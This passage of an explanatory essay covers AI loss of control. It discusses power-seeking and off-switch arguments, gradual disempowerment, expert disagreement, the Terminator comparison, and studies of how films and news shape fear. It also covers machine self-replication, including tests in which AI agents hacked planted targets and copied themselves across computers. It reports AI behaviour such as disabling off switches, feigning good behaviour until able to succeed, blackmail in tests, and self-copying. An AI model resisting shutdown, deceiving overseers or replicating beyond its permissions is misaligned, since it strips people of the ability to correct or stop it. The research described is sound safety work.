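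However, Tarsney also proves that no definition of this kind can rank every pair of positions. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly needs to avoid the few bad ones, whereas an agent that is hard to please needs a way to reach the few good ones. We often can't say which position an agent would prefer without knowing which sort it is.

The argument is more informative if an AI could gain near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It may not be very informative if even the strongest have rivals and seeking power is risky. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether one AI system could ever get far enough ahead of everyone else to have such power, and no theorem about goals can settle that.

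Seeking power also doesn't have to mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them has complete power over the pizza, and nobody loses any. But when people and machines want different things and neither will give way, one side can usually get its way only if the other can't stop it.

The off-switch calculation raises two more doubts. One is whether real systems maximise anything. A language model learns to continue text and then to produce outputs that earn reward, and nothing requires it to multiply probabilities by values. But if training rewards finished tasks strongly enough, a system could learn to get around whatever stands in its way, including people, without making any such calculation. It would probably be less consistent than the system in the example. It might leave the switch alone one day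 and disable it the next, and that inconsistency would make a sustained campaign against people less likely but also make testing less reassuring.

The other doubt is whether training can instil the penalty reliably. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. But developers do know something, because they are trying to produce the aversion. They may well succeed most of the time, and Tarsney finds it unclear whether reliably removing the unwanted tendencies will be hard. But succeeding most of the time may not be enough. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, and most people would worry at much lower odds.

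### Handing over control bit by bit

People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. The power company that hands its decisions to AI agents over ten years is a small-scale example.

Kulveit and colleagues described a much larger unintended harm in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can influence these institutions by voting and spending, but also by being able to stop working or cooperating. If AI can do nearly all the work more cheaply, the institutions could keep running while depending on people less and less.

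The changes could reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to ordinary citizens, and those companies have more money to spend on influencing its laws. Each step might look sensible to the people taking it. A firm that kept its staff could lose business to one that replaced them with AI, so even managers who disliked the trend might go along with it. By the time people wanted their influence back, they might no longer have the power to demand it.

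*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI disrupts institutions badly enough, there may be nobody in charge. Grey and Segerie describe a danger they call enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves.

A little evidence suggests that this kind of dependence can develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a clinical study in which, after several months of using AI, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions, participants were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

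These findings are a long way from humanity losing control of its future. The doctors could presumably regain their skill with practice, and people have stopped doing many things for themselves before. Few drivers can now cross a country using a paper map, but this hasn't given satellite navigation companies control over their lives. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that earlier machines replaced particular skills and left people indispensable for everything else, while AI might eventually replace almost all human skills. Whether the slower route is a serious danger depends heavily on whether that happens, and on whether people keep some way of taking decisions back.

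AI could do great harm without anyone wanting it and without any AI system having a dangerous goal. This could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

### How likely experts think it is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives no probability for loss of control, a term it uses only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Its chapter on the subject covers systems that actively undermine control, not slower ways of losing it.

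Other bodies define loss of control differently. The UN panel's definition requires only that people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, but includes cases in which people passively give it up. An agent that its operators couldn't stop for an afternoon would arguably meet the UN panel's definition but not the Singapore one. Two experts who give very different odds of losing control may therefore be estimating different events.

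The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also records disagreement among its own experts about whether a catastrophic loss of control is plausible. Some consider it implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it could be, and some regard human extinction as a plausible result. The report attributes these differences to differing views on what future systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do, and where people will deploy them.

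A loss of control would require a system that is able to undermine control, is inclined to do so, and has the chance. The needed abilities include deceiving people, evading monitoring, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. In February the experts judged that no current system had these abilities at the necessary level. For example, agents still lost track of longer tasks, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

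Part of that assessment was soon out of date. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and co-chairs the UN panel, said in September that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together over the summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are nearly the same three conditions. But because Bengio helped lead both groups, their agreement on the framework doesn't independently confirm that it's correct.

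The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's full assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is. It concludes only that stopping the agents this time doesn't show that people will stay in control of more capable ones.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models and neglects ordinary legal liability. The criticism has some merit, since an agent can't break into another company if its makers have properly sealed it off. But the panel says the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, and the two explanations are compatible, because someone left a security gap and the agents used it.

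### Compared with the popular picture

The popular fear and the technical argument end in similar disasters, so they are easy to confuse. The table shows how they differ, with the slower route in its own column.

| | Popular picture | Argument from goals | Slower route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | The machine wakes up | Not needed | Not needed |
| Hatred | It resents or fears people | People are in the way | Systems may do as their owners ask |
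| Robots | Often an army of them | Software with enough access | Ordinary office software |
| Sudden attack | Usually | Possible | No, it could take decades |
| Human order | None | None | None, though people approve the steps |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines abilities such as deception purely by what a system does and the effects of its actions, and makes no assumption about whether the system is conscious.

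Robots matter less than they do in films because so much of the world already runs on computers. A system that could move money, write convincing messages and operate machinery remotely might do a great deal of damage without a robot body, though having one would give it another resource.

The difference over sudden attacks is smaller than it may appear. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, says that loss of control probably wouldn't happen overnight, despite Hollywood's portrayals. It quotes Ernest Hemingway's description of going bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." But the argument from goals allows for a surprise attack, because a system that expects people to stop an early attempt has a reason to behave well until it can succeed. People might therefore see nothing unusual beforehand.

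People who fear a machine uprising and many AI safety researchers agree that a machine could do terrible harm that no person ordered or wanted. Others think that harmful AI always needs a person who intends the harm.

### The argument over *The Terminator*

AI safety writers disagree about whether to encourage comparisons with films, especially *The Terminator*, and many dislike them. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the real risk by making it sound ridiculous. In a 2018 interview with the writer Sam Harris, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody serious was suggesting that computers would spontaneously start wanting to be nasty to people.

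Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, states the standard objection that the danger comes from indifference rather than malevolence. Eden calls a spontaneous robot uprising an irrational scenario that projects human traits onto machines, and complains that critics often attack film plots instead of researchers' arguments.

The Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug disagrees, arguing that these writers have misremembered the film. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat and, in the sequel, because they try to switch it off. Neither film mentions hatred. skluug suspects that people are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives an angry speech comparing humanity to a plague. Another article rejecting the comparison wrongly described Skynet as something people built to slaughter other people, which would make the story about misuse.

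skluug argues that the core of *The Terminator* is accurate: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. The time travel is absurd, and the fight between people and machines is too even. But a superintelligent opponent would make the real danger worse than the film's, which doesn't weaken the comparison. skluug thinks that many experts reject the comparison mainly because they are afraid of sounding crazy, and considers this dishonest and bad strategy. People who are told that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then that machines might kill everybody, will reasonably wonder what the difference is.

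skluug is right about Skynet's motive. Its reason for fighting back is the one in the off-switch calculation, with nuclear weapons in place of a locked door. "Indifference" is also too mild a word for some of what researchers fear. It fits the agent that blacked out a city to save money, but not the one that set out to defeat its engineers.

The other side has a better case about the parts of the story other than that motive. Skynet becomes self-aware at a precise time one morning, and in the first film it decides humanity's fate in a microsecond. Nothing in the story resembles a badly chosen reward, or ten years of sensible decisions that nobody can reverse. A person who learned about AI from *The Terminator* would know roughly why a machine might resist its operators, but would probably watch for signs that it had become self-aware rather than the more useful sign that it had started working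 around its off switch.

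## Whether films and news create the fear

Some people learned about AI from *The Terminator*, and many commentators think this is why the public fears hostile machines. An Asia Times article is headlined *AGI dread owes more to sci-fi than real machine learning*. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews with experts from several disciplines, some of whom thought the public would probably associate AI with a robot uprising. A 2018 article from ICDS, a defence research centre in Estonia, quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

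The claim is that films and news give people their pictures of dangerous AI, such as the metal skeleton with red eyes, and also make them more worried than they would otherwise be. A person can think of Skynet whenever somebody mentions AI without being at all worried, while someone who has seen none of the films can be very worried after reading about a cyberattack.

### Why a correlation can't settle it

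Finding that people who watch such films are more afraid of AI would not by itself show that the films frightened them. People who already feared machines may have chosen those films, or something else, such as a gloomy view of the future, may lead people to both the films and the fear.

The opposite result would be just as hard to interpret. Many science fiction fans like technology, which is partly why they watch it. If they start out much less worried than average, the films could make them more worried and a poll would still show them as calmer than other people.

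An experiment avoids both problems. Researchers choose at random who sees the film or reads the article, so the groups start out alike on average. Any later difference too large to be due to chance then comes from the film or article. But the exposure is usually short, and researchers often measure its effect within the hour, whereas the claim is about decades of films.

### Surveys from before chatbots

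Most of the survey evidence dates from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. At that time, the public knew AI mainly from films, news and voice assistants such as Siri. People who now use chatbots every week may respond differently.

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States that spring. They listed things AI might be able to do and let people tick as many as they liked. About half ticked replacing human jobs, and 19% ticked taking over the world.

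People who thought that entertainment depicts AI realistically were slightly more likely to expect what the researchers call "apocalyptic robots". Of the 455 people who found screen AI realistic, 24% ticked the answer about AI taking over the world, compared with 19% of the 175 who found it unrealistic. With groups of this size, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a significant result (p = .005), but it seems to depend on the people who took no side on realism, who were the least likely to tick that answer.

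Leaving out people with no view either way, 83% of those who found screen AI realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who found screen AI unrealistic. Those who found it realistic were also less likely to say that AI could take jobs or run surveillance. Films don't seem to have terrified this group. Some of them may have been thinking of friendly robots when they judged realism, since more people in the survey associated AI with helpful robots (647) than with killer robots (527).

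Where people said they learned about AI made no difference to whether they thought it could take over the world, and those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think so. The small link between this belief and finding *The Terminator* realistic could arise because someone who already expects a takeover has a good reason to call the film realistic.

By contrast, the University of Delaware's *Artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that in another survey from March 2020, 67% of Americans who often watch science fiction wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who don't watch it. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because such films often portray AI negatively.

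The survey can't show whether the films raised or lowered support for AI, because nobody knows how many frequent viewers would have favoured developing it if they had never seen a science fiction film. If the figure were 75%, the films would have lowered support among frequent viewers by eight points, even though that group would still be 12 points ahead of everyone else.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) reported more results from the same survey in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They had asked 1,936 people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought of AI. Almost half gave a general answer about technology, most often robots. Another 13% mentioned dangers, which the researchers call the "Pandora's box" way of thinking, and 11% mentioned a fictional AI. Only 35 people named the Terminator or Skynet, and 56 said that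 AI would take over or end the world.

The more science fiction people watched, the more likely they were to name a fictional AI. Each step up a four-step viewing scale raised the odds by about a third. But frequent viewers were no more likely than others to mention dangers. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both dangers and benefits.

The researchers questioned 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. Those who had followed technology news almost every day in March had become more favourable towards AI, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale compared with those who rarely followed it. Watching science fiction predicted a change only in combination with the other habits in the survey, following technology news and talking about technology.

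Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of the news coverage between the two rounds presented AI as progress and 33% presented it as a danger. If the news had any effect in 2020, it probably made the people who followed it most closely like AI more. It could have the opposite effect in a year when the news is about AI agents breaking into companies. Questioning the same people twice gives better evidence than questioning them once, but people who were already warming to AI may have followed the news more closely as a result.

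Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also separate the two kinds of media in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, which examines how exposure to AI in news and in entertainment is associated with what people expect of AI. They describe the two as having "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways". If so, it makes little sense to ask how "the media" as a whole affect people's fears. But these findings are also associations, so they can't show that the exposure came before the expectations.

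### Experiments with killer robots

The best-known experiment on this question is about autonomous weapons. Campaigners who want to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to scare the public. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists who describe their work in Good Authority, tested whether the name makes people more hostile to the weapons. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for a paper published in 2018. They also asked everyone which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards.

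Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't change how many people supported a campaign to ban them. She concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots are scary, whatever anyone calls them.

Heavy viewers of science fiction, however, were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and more so if they had just answered the questions about films. The first result is another correlation, since nobody was assigned to watch science fiction. The second is stronger evidence, because the experiment varied the order of the questions. It suggests that films can influence the opinions of people who know them very well, at least when something reminds them of the films.

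This also seems at odds with the Delaware survey, in which frequent viewers were more favorable toward AI. The two results can both be true if fans like AI in general but dislike the idea of arming it. Opposing autonomous weapons is also different from expecting machines to rebel, because an army that sends a robot to kill somebody has started the harm. When people in the experiment explained their fears in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons and seldom mentioned science fiction.

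Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of pictures directly. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 people, so it isn't independent of the other Delaware results. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read a sentence saying AI could improve lives, some read one saying it could spell the end of humanity, and others read both or neither. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned people to see pictures of voice assistants, real household robots or menacing film AIs, or no pictures. The film pictures showed a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film.

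The pictures alone made no significant difference to support for AI. People who read the hopeful sentence supported AI a little more than people who read the alarming one (2.59 versus 2.41 on a scale from 0 to 4, d = 0.17), but neither group differed significantly from people who read no such sentence. Pictures and words together made a somewhat larger difference, with average support ranging from 2.70 among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw the voice assistants to 2.22 among people who read the alarming sentence and saw Skynet and Ultron.

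A picture of a Terminator may therefore add to the effect of text that is already alarming. Newspapers use such pictures in roughly this way, so the researchers tested a realistic combination. But the combined effect on support for developing and funding AI was small, and the researchers did not ask participants whether a machine might attack.

Only one of these experiments used a whole film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 saw a science fiction comedy without robots. All the students answered questions about robots that care for the elderly after the film and again about two weeks later.

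People who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what such a robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and almost all of this difference remained after two weeks. They were not significantly more willing to use one. The researchers did find an indirect effect, in which people with a clearer idea of the robot felt that it suited them better and so were more willing to use it. The researchers suspect that a clearer idea may also have put some people off, which would cancel out this effect.

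The experiment had only 56 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on willingness. The robot in the film is friendly, and the researchers say a film about a dangerous technology might have had worse effects. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence that a film can give people a lasting picture without clearly changing what they want.

Films may shape people's ideas about robots less than they seem to. *Optimus Primed*, a 2020 study by the communication researcher Jaime Banks, found that the film robots people remembered had little connection to their ideas of what robots are and how they work. Sympathy for those robots may have led people to judge a real one more kindly.

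All these experiments share a weakness, which is that most Americans had presumably seen killer robots on screen long before any researcher showed them one. If films had already made people afraid, one more picture of Skynet would change very little. Answering Scharre's question properly would require a country that had never seen *The Terminator* but was otherwise like the United States. The experiments are good evidence against a large immediate effect, but they don't measure the cumulative effect of forty years of such films.

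### Does it matter if the AI "thinks"?

News reports could also cause fear through their choice of words. Techdirt objected that "going rogue" makes software sound human, and many researchers similarly object to saying that an AI "thinks", "wants" or "decides". They worry that readers will take such words literally and expect a machine with intentions of its own.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this at New York University between January and May 2026, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited 900 Americans online and tried to exclude anyone with a background in computing. Most participants had already used a chatbot. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers then left out some participants, including anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right,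 which left 815 people.

Of the five packets of articles, two explained large language models and two explained the recommendation systems that suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. Each subject had one version that described AI in human-like terms and one that didn't. The researchers kept the facts the same but changed the verbs and who was acting. In the human-like version, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Similarly, an AI might "craft" an essay in the first version, while a person uses AI to produce it in the second.

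The fifth packet contained warnings that the researchers took from published articles and didn't edit for human-like language. One came from a paper on catastrophic risks, one from a newspaper article about a famous AI scientist who left Google to speak about the dangers, and one from a company's report on AI models that used blackmail in tests.

People rated how far they agreed with three relevant sets of statements, about losing control of AI, how much testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. They also answered questions about jobs and about who is responsible for harm. Scores in the table are averages on five-point scales, where higher numbers mean more worry about control, more faith in testing, and a better opinion of AI's effect on society.

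| Packet | People | Loss of control, before and after | Faith in testing, before and after | Effect on society, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17, 2.88 | 2.14, 2.32 | 2.20, 2.33 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23, 2.81 | 2.07, 2.34 | 1.84, 1.97 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19, 2.44 | 2.22, 2.38 | 2.13, 2.23 |
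| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18, 2.49 | 2.33, 2.46 | 2.05, 2.09 |
| Warnings | 97 | 3.21, 3.07 | 2.17, 1.85 | 2.25, 1.85 |

Human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues judged this using Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the results. For loss of control, with both subjects combined, the results were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had the sort of effect the researchers had thought plausible. They count a factor above three as moderate evidence and one above ten as strong.

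The evidence is weaker for language models alone, which are what most people now mean by AI. The factor for them was only 1.9, which the researchers treat as inconclusive. Worry about control fell by 0.29 points after the human-like version and by 0.41 after the plain one, so the wording may still have a small effect.

The warnings lowered people's opinions of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points and their faith in testing by 0.32, while both rose slightly in the other four groups. A drop of 0.40 is equivalent to two in five people moving one step down the scale, for instance from "neutral" to "slightly negative". The Bayes factor in favour of a real change was more than 147,000 for the effect on society and about 37 for testing.

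The result for loss of control, the question closest to the fear of hostile machines, is less clear. Worry fell from 3.21 to 3.07 after the warnings, but the change was inconclusive (p = .092). The drop probably doesn't mean that articles about blackmailing machines reassured anyone, because the researchers asked different questions before and after, and the later ones were harder to agree with. One of the earlier statements was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while a later one was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off.

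Comparing the groups with each other is fairer, because everybody answered the same questions at the end and the groups had started out almost level. People who read the warnings finished at 3.07, those who read about language models at 2.88 and 2.81, and those who read about recommendation systems at 2.44 and 2.49. This suggests that the warnings left people more worried about losing control than neutral articles would have. However, Hou and colleagues don't report a test of this difference, and excluding people after the comprehension questions may have made the groups slightly less alike.

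The same figures suggest that the subject of an article matters more than its verbs. People who had just read about Netflix recommendations were clearly less worried about control than people who had read about language models, whichever wording they got. This is presumably because it is hard to imagine being unable to switch off film recommendations.

These questions are also unusually useful for the argument over who would start the harm, because the researchers told people to consider only the AI system's behaviour, not the intentions of its developers or operators. Most polls don't specify this. Even so, someone could agree that people might be unable to turn AI off without expecting it to attack.

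Hou and colleagues caution that human-like wording could still affect people who meet it every day for years, since everyone in the study read the articles once and answered straight away. Small effects could also matter when an article reaches millions of readers. The results for the warnings are also uncertain because nobody checked whether readers still felt the same a week later. Only 97 people read the warnings, and online volunteers aren't typical of the public.

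In a larger study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the harm it already does, or described its benefits. People were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about the threat to human existence. Headlines about the end of the world evidently haven't made it people's main worry about AI, which agrees with polls that let people name their own worries.

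### How much of the claim survives

Films seem to supply some of the images people have of AI. People who watch more science fiction more often think of a fictional AI when somebody mentions the subject, and students who saw a single film had a clearer idea of a robot for at least two weeks afterward. The evidence is moderate and comes mainly from one very small experiment and a 2020 survey in which only about one person in nine mentioned fiction.

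The evidence that films make people more worried is weak. Reminders and pictures of killer robots had no overall effect, and frequent viewers, if anything, liked AI more than other people did. The exception is the heavy viewers in Carpenter and Young's experiment. But no experiment can undo a lifetime of films, so these results don't show that films have had no effect.

There is better evidence for the effect of explicit warnings. One good experiment from 2026 shows that they can lower people's opinion of AI and their faith in safety testing within an hour. It also suggests, less certainly, that warnings add to worry about losing control of AI. It can't show how long these effects last. Real events may have a stronger effect, but none of these studies tested one, and polls on everyday harm from AI barely moved over a summer full of news about rogue agents.

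Even strong evidence that films created the fear wouldn't show that it is mistaken. Someone who learned from a disaster film that the sea draws back before a tsunami is still right to run when they see it happen. Whether AI could turn on people depends on what AI systems can do and are inclined to do, and a critic has to address those questions even if a person's worry began with *The Terminator*.

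## Machines that copy themselves, in stories and in laboratory tests

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut stops HAL by disconnecting it. If a machine had already copied itself, disconnecting it would leave the copies running. A system self-replicates if it makes working copies of itself that can make further copies. Writers worried about such machines long before electronic computers existed, and researchers have been testing since at least 2023 whether AI systems can self-replicate.

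### An idea older than computers

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving and that people would one day be to them what horses and dogs are to us. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he answered the objection that machines can't breed. He pointed out that red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Machines, he suggested, might likewise reproduce with people's help.

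In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. To build a copy, the machine needs a description of itself, and the copy needs that description too. If the description had to include a description of the description, it would never end. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) explains that von Neumann's solution was to use the description twice. The machine first follows it as instructions for building the offspring, then copies it into the offspring without interpreting it. Living cells use their DNA in much the same way.

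Capek's Robots win their revolt but don't know how to make more Robots, whereas the automatic factories in Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955) can copy themselves. People built the factories for wartime supplies, but the factories keep producing after the war and use up the resources that the survivors need. The survivors trick the factories into fighting each other, but one factory shoots out seeds that grow into new factories. In John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive programmer releases a "tapeworm" that spreads through the national computer network and publishes the government's secrets. Nobody can remove it without taking down the network. Programmers now use the word "worm" for any program that spreads by itself from computer to computer.

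The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the fear its best-known name, "grey goo", in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a machine of about a billion atoms, far too small to see, that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they hadn't run out of raw material long before. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about the same danger in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He argued that a single self-copying robot, microbe or tiny machine can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

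These writers disagree about whether a person has to start the spread. Nobody in "Autofac" wants the factories to spread. Brunner's hero releases his worm on purpose, and readers are meant to approve. Joy feared both accidents and deliberate attacks by small groups, who would need only the right knowledge to do enormous damage.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet from a computer at MIT so that nobody would trace it to him. According to the appeal court that later heard his case, he wanted to show how poor network security was, and he designed the worm to take up little of a computer's time so that it would go unnoticed.

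Morris had foreseen that copies could pile up. His worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and usually didn't install another if it did. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by making a computer always report that it had a copy, so Morris had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven.

That was far too often. If copies elsewhere on the network checked a computer 70 times in a day, it would end up with about ten extra copies, each of which went on to check other computers. Machines at universities, military sites and research centres became very slow or crashed. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard arranged for an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. People usually say the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time,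 but this was only a guess.

Morris ordered the worm to spread and intended it to get into other people's computers, but he neither ordered nor intended the crashes. So a person deliberately started the break-ins but not most of the damage. A court convicted him in 1990, and the appeal court held that the conviction required only intent to gain unauthorised access, not intent to cause the harm that followed. He got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

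The worm had no intelligence or aims of its own. It spread out of its author's control because he chose a bad number, and after that he was no more able to stop it than anyone else.

### Grey goo would have to be deliberate

In 2004 Drexler changed the emphasis of his warning. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that nobody would produce grey goo by accident.

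Early proposals for building things molecule by molecule relied on tiny machines that copied themselves. Phoenix and Drexler said that a small factory could do the same work better, with its machines fixed in place and people supplying the chemicals and instructions. These machines could not move about, live off natural materials or mutate. A runaway replicator would need many abilities that are useless in a factory, so somebody would have to add them on purpose, which would be very difficult and bring little benefit. Phoenix and Drexler thought governments should ban such devices, but they worried more about ordinary weapons made with the new technology.

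Their answer for grey goo was that a person would have to start it. The argument is good, but I don't think it transfers well to AI. A molecular machine has to find raw materials and energy, whereas a copied program needs only a computer, and people have already built billions of those. Customers also want AI agents to move files and start programs on other machines as part of routine work. An agent could therefore acquire most of the skills it needs to copy itself even if nobody set out to build a replicator. This doesn't show that it would use them to do so.

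### Why copying frightens people

In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed research on how people judge risks. In one study, people rated 81 hazards, including bicycles and nuclear weapons, on a long list of characteristics. Two factors accounted for most of the differences. Hazards score high on the first, which Slovic called "dread", if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they hurt. The second, "unknown risk", covers dangers that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

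Dread mattered more for what people wanted done about a hazard. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated. Experts' judgements of risk were much less related to dread and more closely followed expected annual deaths.

Nobody in these studies rated AI that copies itself, but it would presumably score high on both factors because it is new, would spread out of sight, and removes the most obvious means of control, the off switch. Slovic also noted that a small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a genetics laboratory, can alarm people more than a train crash that kills many, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. This may be why a laboratory test that hurt nobody can make headlines around the world.

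Dread can be reasonable, since a threat that really is hard to stop is worth worrying about before it has killed anyone. But the dread is about control, not who started the threat, and a worm that a criminal released could be just as hard to stop as one that nobody intended.

### When copies multiply and when they die out

If there is one copy today and the number doubles every day, there will be 1,024 copies after 10 days, and nobody may have noticed them. After 20 days there will be 1,048,576, half of which appeared on the last day. People usually have this kind of growth in mind when they say that a self-copying AI would be unstoppable.

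The calculation assumes that nobody removes any copies. If each copy instead makes an average of 0.8 successors before somebody finds and deletes it, a hundred copies lead to 80, those 80 lead to 64, and so on until none are left. The total, including the first hundred, is 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for diseases, which die out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

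The table starts with 100 copies each time.

| Successors per copy | Copies after 10 rounds | Copies after 20 rounds | Copies in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 36 | 2,000 |
| 1.2 | 619 | 3,834 | Rises until something changes |
| 2 | 102,400 | About 105 million | Rises until something changes |

The average number of successors per copy depends on how many computers a copy tries before somebody removes it and how often it succeeds. Four tries with a 20% chance of success give an average of 0.8 successors, and six tries give 1.2. Defenders can shrink the population without catching every copy if they bring the average below one by finding copies sooner or securing more computers. But a small increase that takes the average above one can turn a minor problem into a disaster. The average will fall as copies run out of suitable computers, and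 could rise if they get better at breaking in.

### Can an AI system copy itself?

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were the first to attract wide attention by claiming that AI could copy itself. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two AI systems had done so, one using a model from Meta and the other a model from Alibaba. A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to 70% for one with 123 billion. A copy counted only if it ran separately from the original and responded to requests.

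The "no human intervention" in the title refers only to what happened after the researchers told each system to copy itself. They let it work out how, but gave it a computer to copy itself to. They mainly used models that anyone can download. A system that uses a closed model, such as one of OpenAI's, only sends requests to the company's servers, so its copies would stop working as soon as the company shut those servers down.

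Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, separately tested the skills a model would need to copy itself. Its *RepliBench* tests cover getting hold of a model's files, setting up copies on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping the copies running beyond human reach. Given ten tries, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine when the institute used the hardest versions. Every model failed an identity check like those that banks use. A model that lacks some of these skills probably can't copy itself outside a test, and even one that has them all might fail to combine them.

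The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research in the United States told AI agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of themselves there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). The researchers had planted a security flaw in each target and left out the extra defences that a real company would normally have. In one run, an Alibaba model started on a computer in Canada with a single instruction. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had spread to computers in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The researchers, who had rented all four computers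 for the test, then ended the run.

| Model | Files it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Alibaba's model | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Alibaba's model | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
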